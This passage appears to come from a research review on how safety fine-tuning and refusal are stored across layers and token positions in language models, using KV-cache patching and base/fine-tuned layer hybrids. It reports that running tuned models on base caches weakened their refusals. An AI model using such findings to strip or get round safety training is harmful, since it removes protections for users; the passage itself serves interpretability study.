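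In Qwen2.5-7B, most of the shift came from the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) and the chat template, with a further jump at the last prompt token. The user's message usually added little. Loos and Eberle point out that the influential tokens are the same in every training example, so a model can learn to store a behaviour there.

Unlike a model that refuses everything, however, a safety-trained model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It must therefore use the user's words at some point, even if it gathers the result at the template tokens.

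The results also depend on the training method. At a learning rate ten times higher, Qwen2.5 still refused in 100% of cases with the original model's cache. Training every weight had a similar effect. In the settings that exchanged only prompt tokens, the trained habits persisted in 62% to 100% of answers, compared with 0% to 47% for LoRA. A change to the unembedding matrix doesn't seem to explain this, because in the German test, fully updating only the attention and MLP matrices gave almost the same results as updating every weight.

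KV-cache patching locates behaviour by position in the text but gives little information about depth, because the cache includes keys and values from every layer. The results are evidence against a filter that works only while the model is writing, at least for refusals learned with light LoRA training. Loos and Eberle also cite work by Zhiwei Lin and colleagues, who ran instruction-tuned models on their base models' caches and found that most of the models tested became more harmful. Those models kept their own late layers and unembedding matrices while writing, so these parts weren't enough to preserve all their safety behaviour.

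### A change in readout that starts early

Even when a base model already contains the relevant information, training can connect it to the answer in layers well before the last ones. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows this for judgements of whether a text was written by a human or an AI and whether a statement is true. The study doesn't test refusal.

The clearest case involves negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Simple classifiers could predict almost perfectly from the internal states of every base model whether these statements were true, but some of the models answered badly. Supervised fine-tuning corrected the answers. Laubrock then combined early layers from the base model with late layers from the fine-tuned one, in two 32-layer models. The table gives d′, a measure of how well the answers separate true statements from false ones. Guessing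 scores 0, and a negative score means the model tends to rank false statements above true ones.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | First 8 layers from base, rest fine-tuned | First 16 layers from base, rest fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.63 | 3.20 | 3.76 | 0.38 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.87 | 4.15 | 4.15 | −0.94 |

The fine-tuned second half didn't correct the answers when it received the base model's state from layer 16. The essential weight changes were therefore in about layers 9 to 16, although the base model already represented whether the statements were true and seemed to need only a better readout.

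For judgements of authorship, the important layers were even earlier. On summaries of textbook chapters, fine-tuning lowered Apertus's d′ from 0.43 to −0.04. Replacing the fine-tuned model's first 8 layers with those of the base model raised d′ to 0.59.

Laubrock also swapped states at selected tokens. By about halfway through the network, the states at the tokens after the text carried most or all of the change in both kinds of judgement, and the states at the text carried little. In earlier layers, the states at the text sometimes mattered a great deal. In OLMo 2, swapping in the fine-tuned model's states at only the negated statement transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the statement as well as how it used it.

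Refusal could work similarly. A base model might represent harmfulness well, and safety training might teach its middle layers to pass that information to the tokens just before the answer. The base model's information would remain readable, as the late-suppression hypothesis predicts, even if there were no filter near the output.

### When hybrids behave like neither model

A hybrid runs layers on states they never received during training, so its behaviour may reveal little about either original model. In Laubrock's experiments, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range of the two originals. For example, when Apertus's first 8 layers came from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, d′ on the textbook summaries was −0.50, while the originals scored 0.43 and −0.04.

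These hybrids still wrote fluent text, so a test of general language ability wouldn't have revealed the problem. On factual statements that fine-tuning had hardly affected, almost all the hybrids stayed within or close to the original models' range. But the models judged those statements well and were close to guessing on authorship, where a small disturbance can easily reorder the answers.

Damage could also imitate the pattern in Zhou's four-cell test. Suppose that the tuned model prefers its own token by 3 logits and the base model prefers its own by 1, so their values of Y are 3 and −1. If both hybrids were so confused that they had no preference, their values would be 0. Then

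Δ_base = 0 − (−1) = 1
Δ_tuned = 3 − 0 = 3
C = 3 − 1 = 2

The tuned late layers would again seem to keep a third of their effect on the base state, although neither hybrid did anything useful.

Zhou's controls make it unlikely that this explains the whole result. OpenMath2's late layers worked normally on the base model's state, so such hybrids can function. Rotating one model's states to match the other's as closely as possible changed the average interaction only from 1.609 to 1.615, so a simple mismatch of coordinates isn't responsible. Still, Zhou describes the test as a measure of local next-token compatibility and doesn't treat the hybrids as models that could answer users normally.

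If alignment added a self-contained late filter, the aligned late layers should refuse about as often on the base model's state as on the aligned model's own state. The instruction-tuned models didn't come close to an equivalent result, and in Zong and colleagues' Qwen pair, the aligned second half restored only 44 of 100 refusals. But the tuned late layers did have some effect on base states in both studies. These results fit a late change that contributes to the behaviour but relies on earlier changes for much of its effect.
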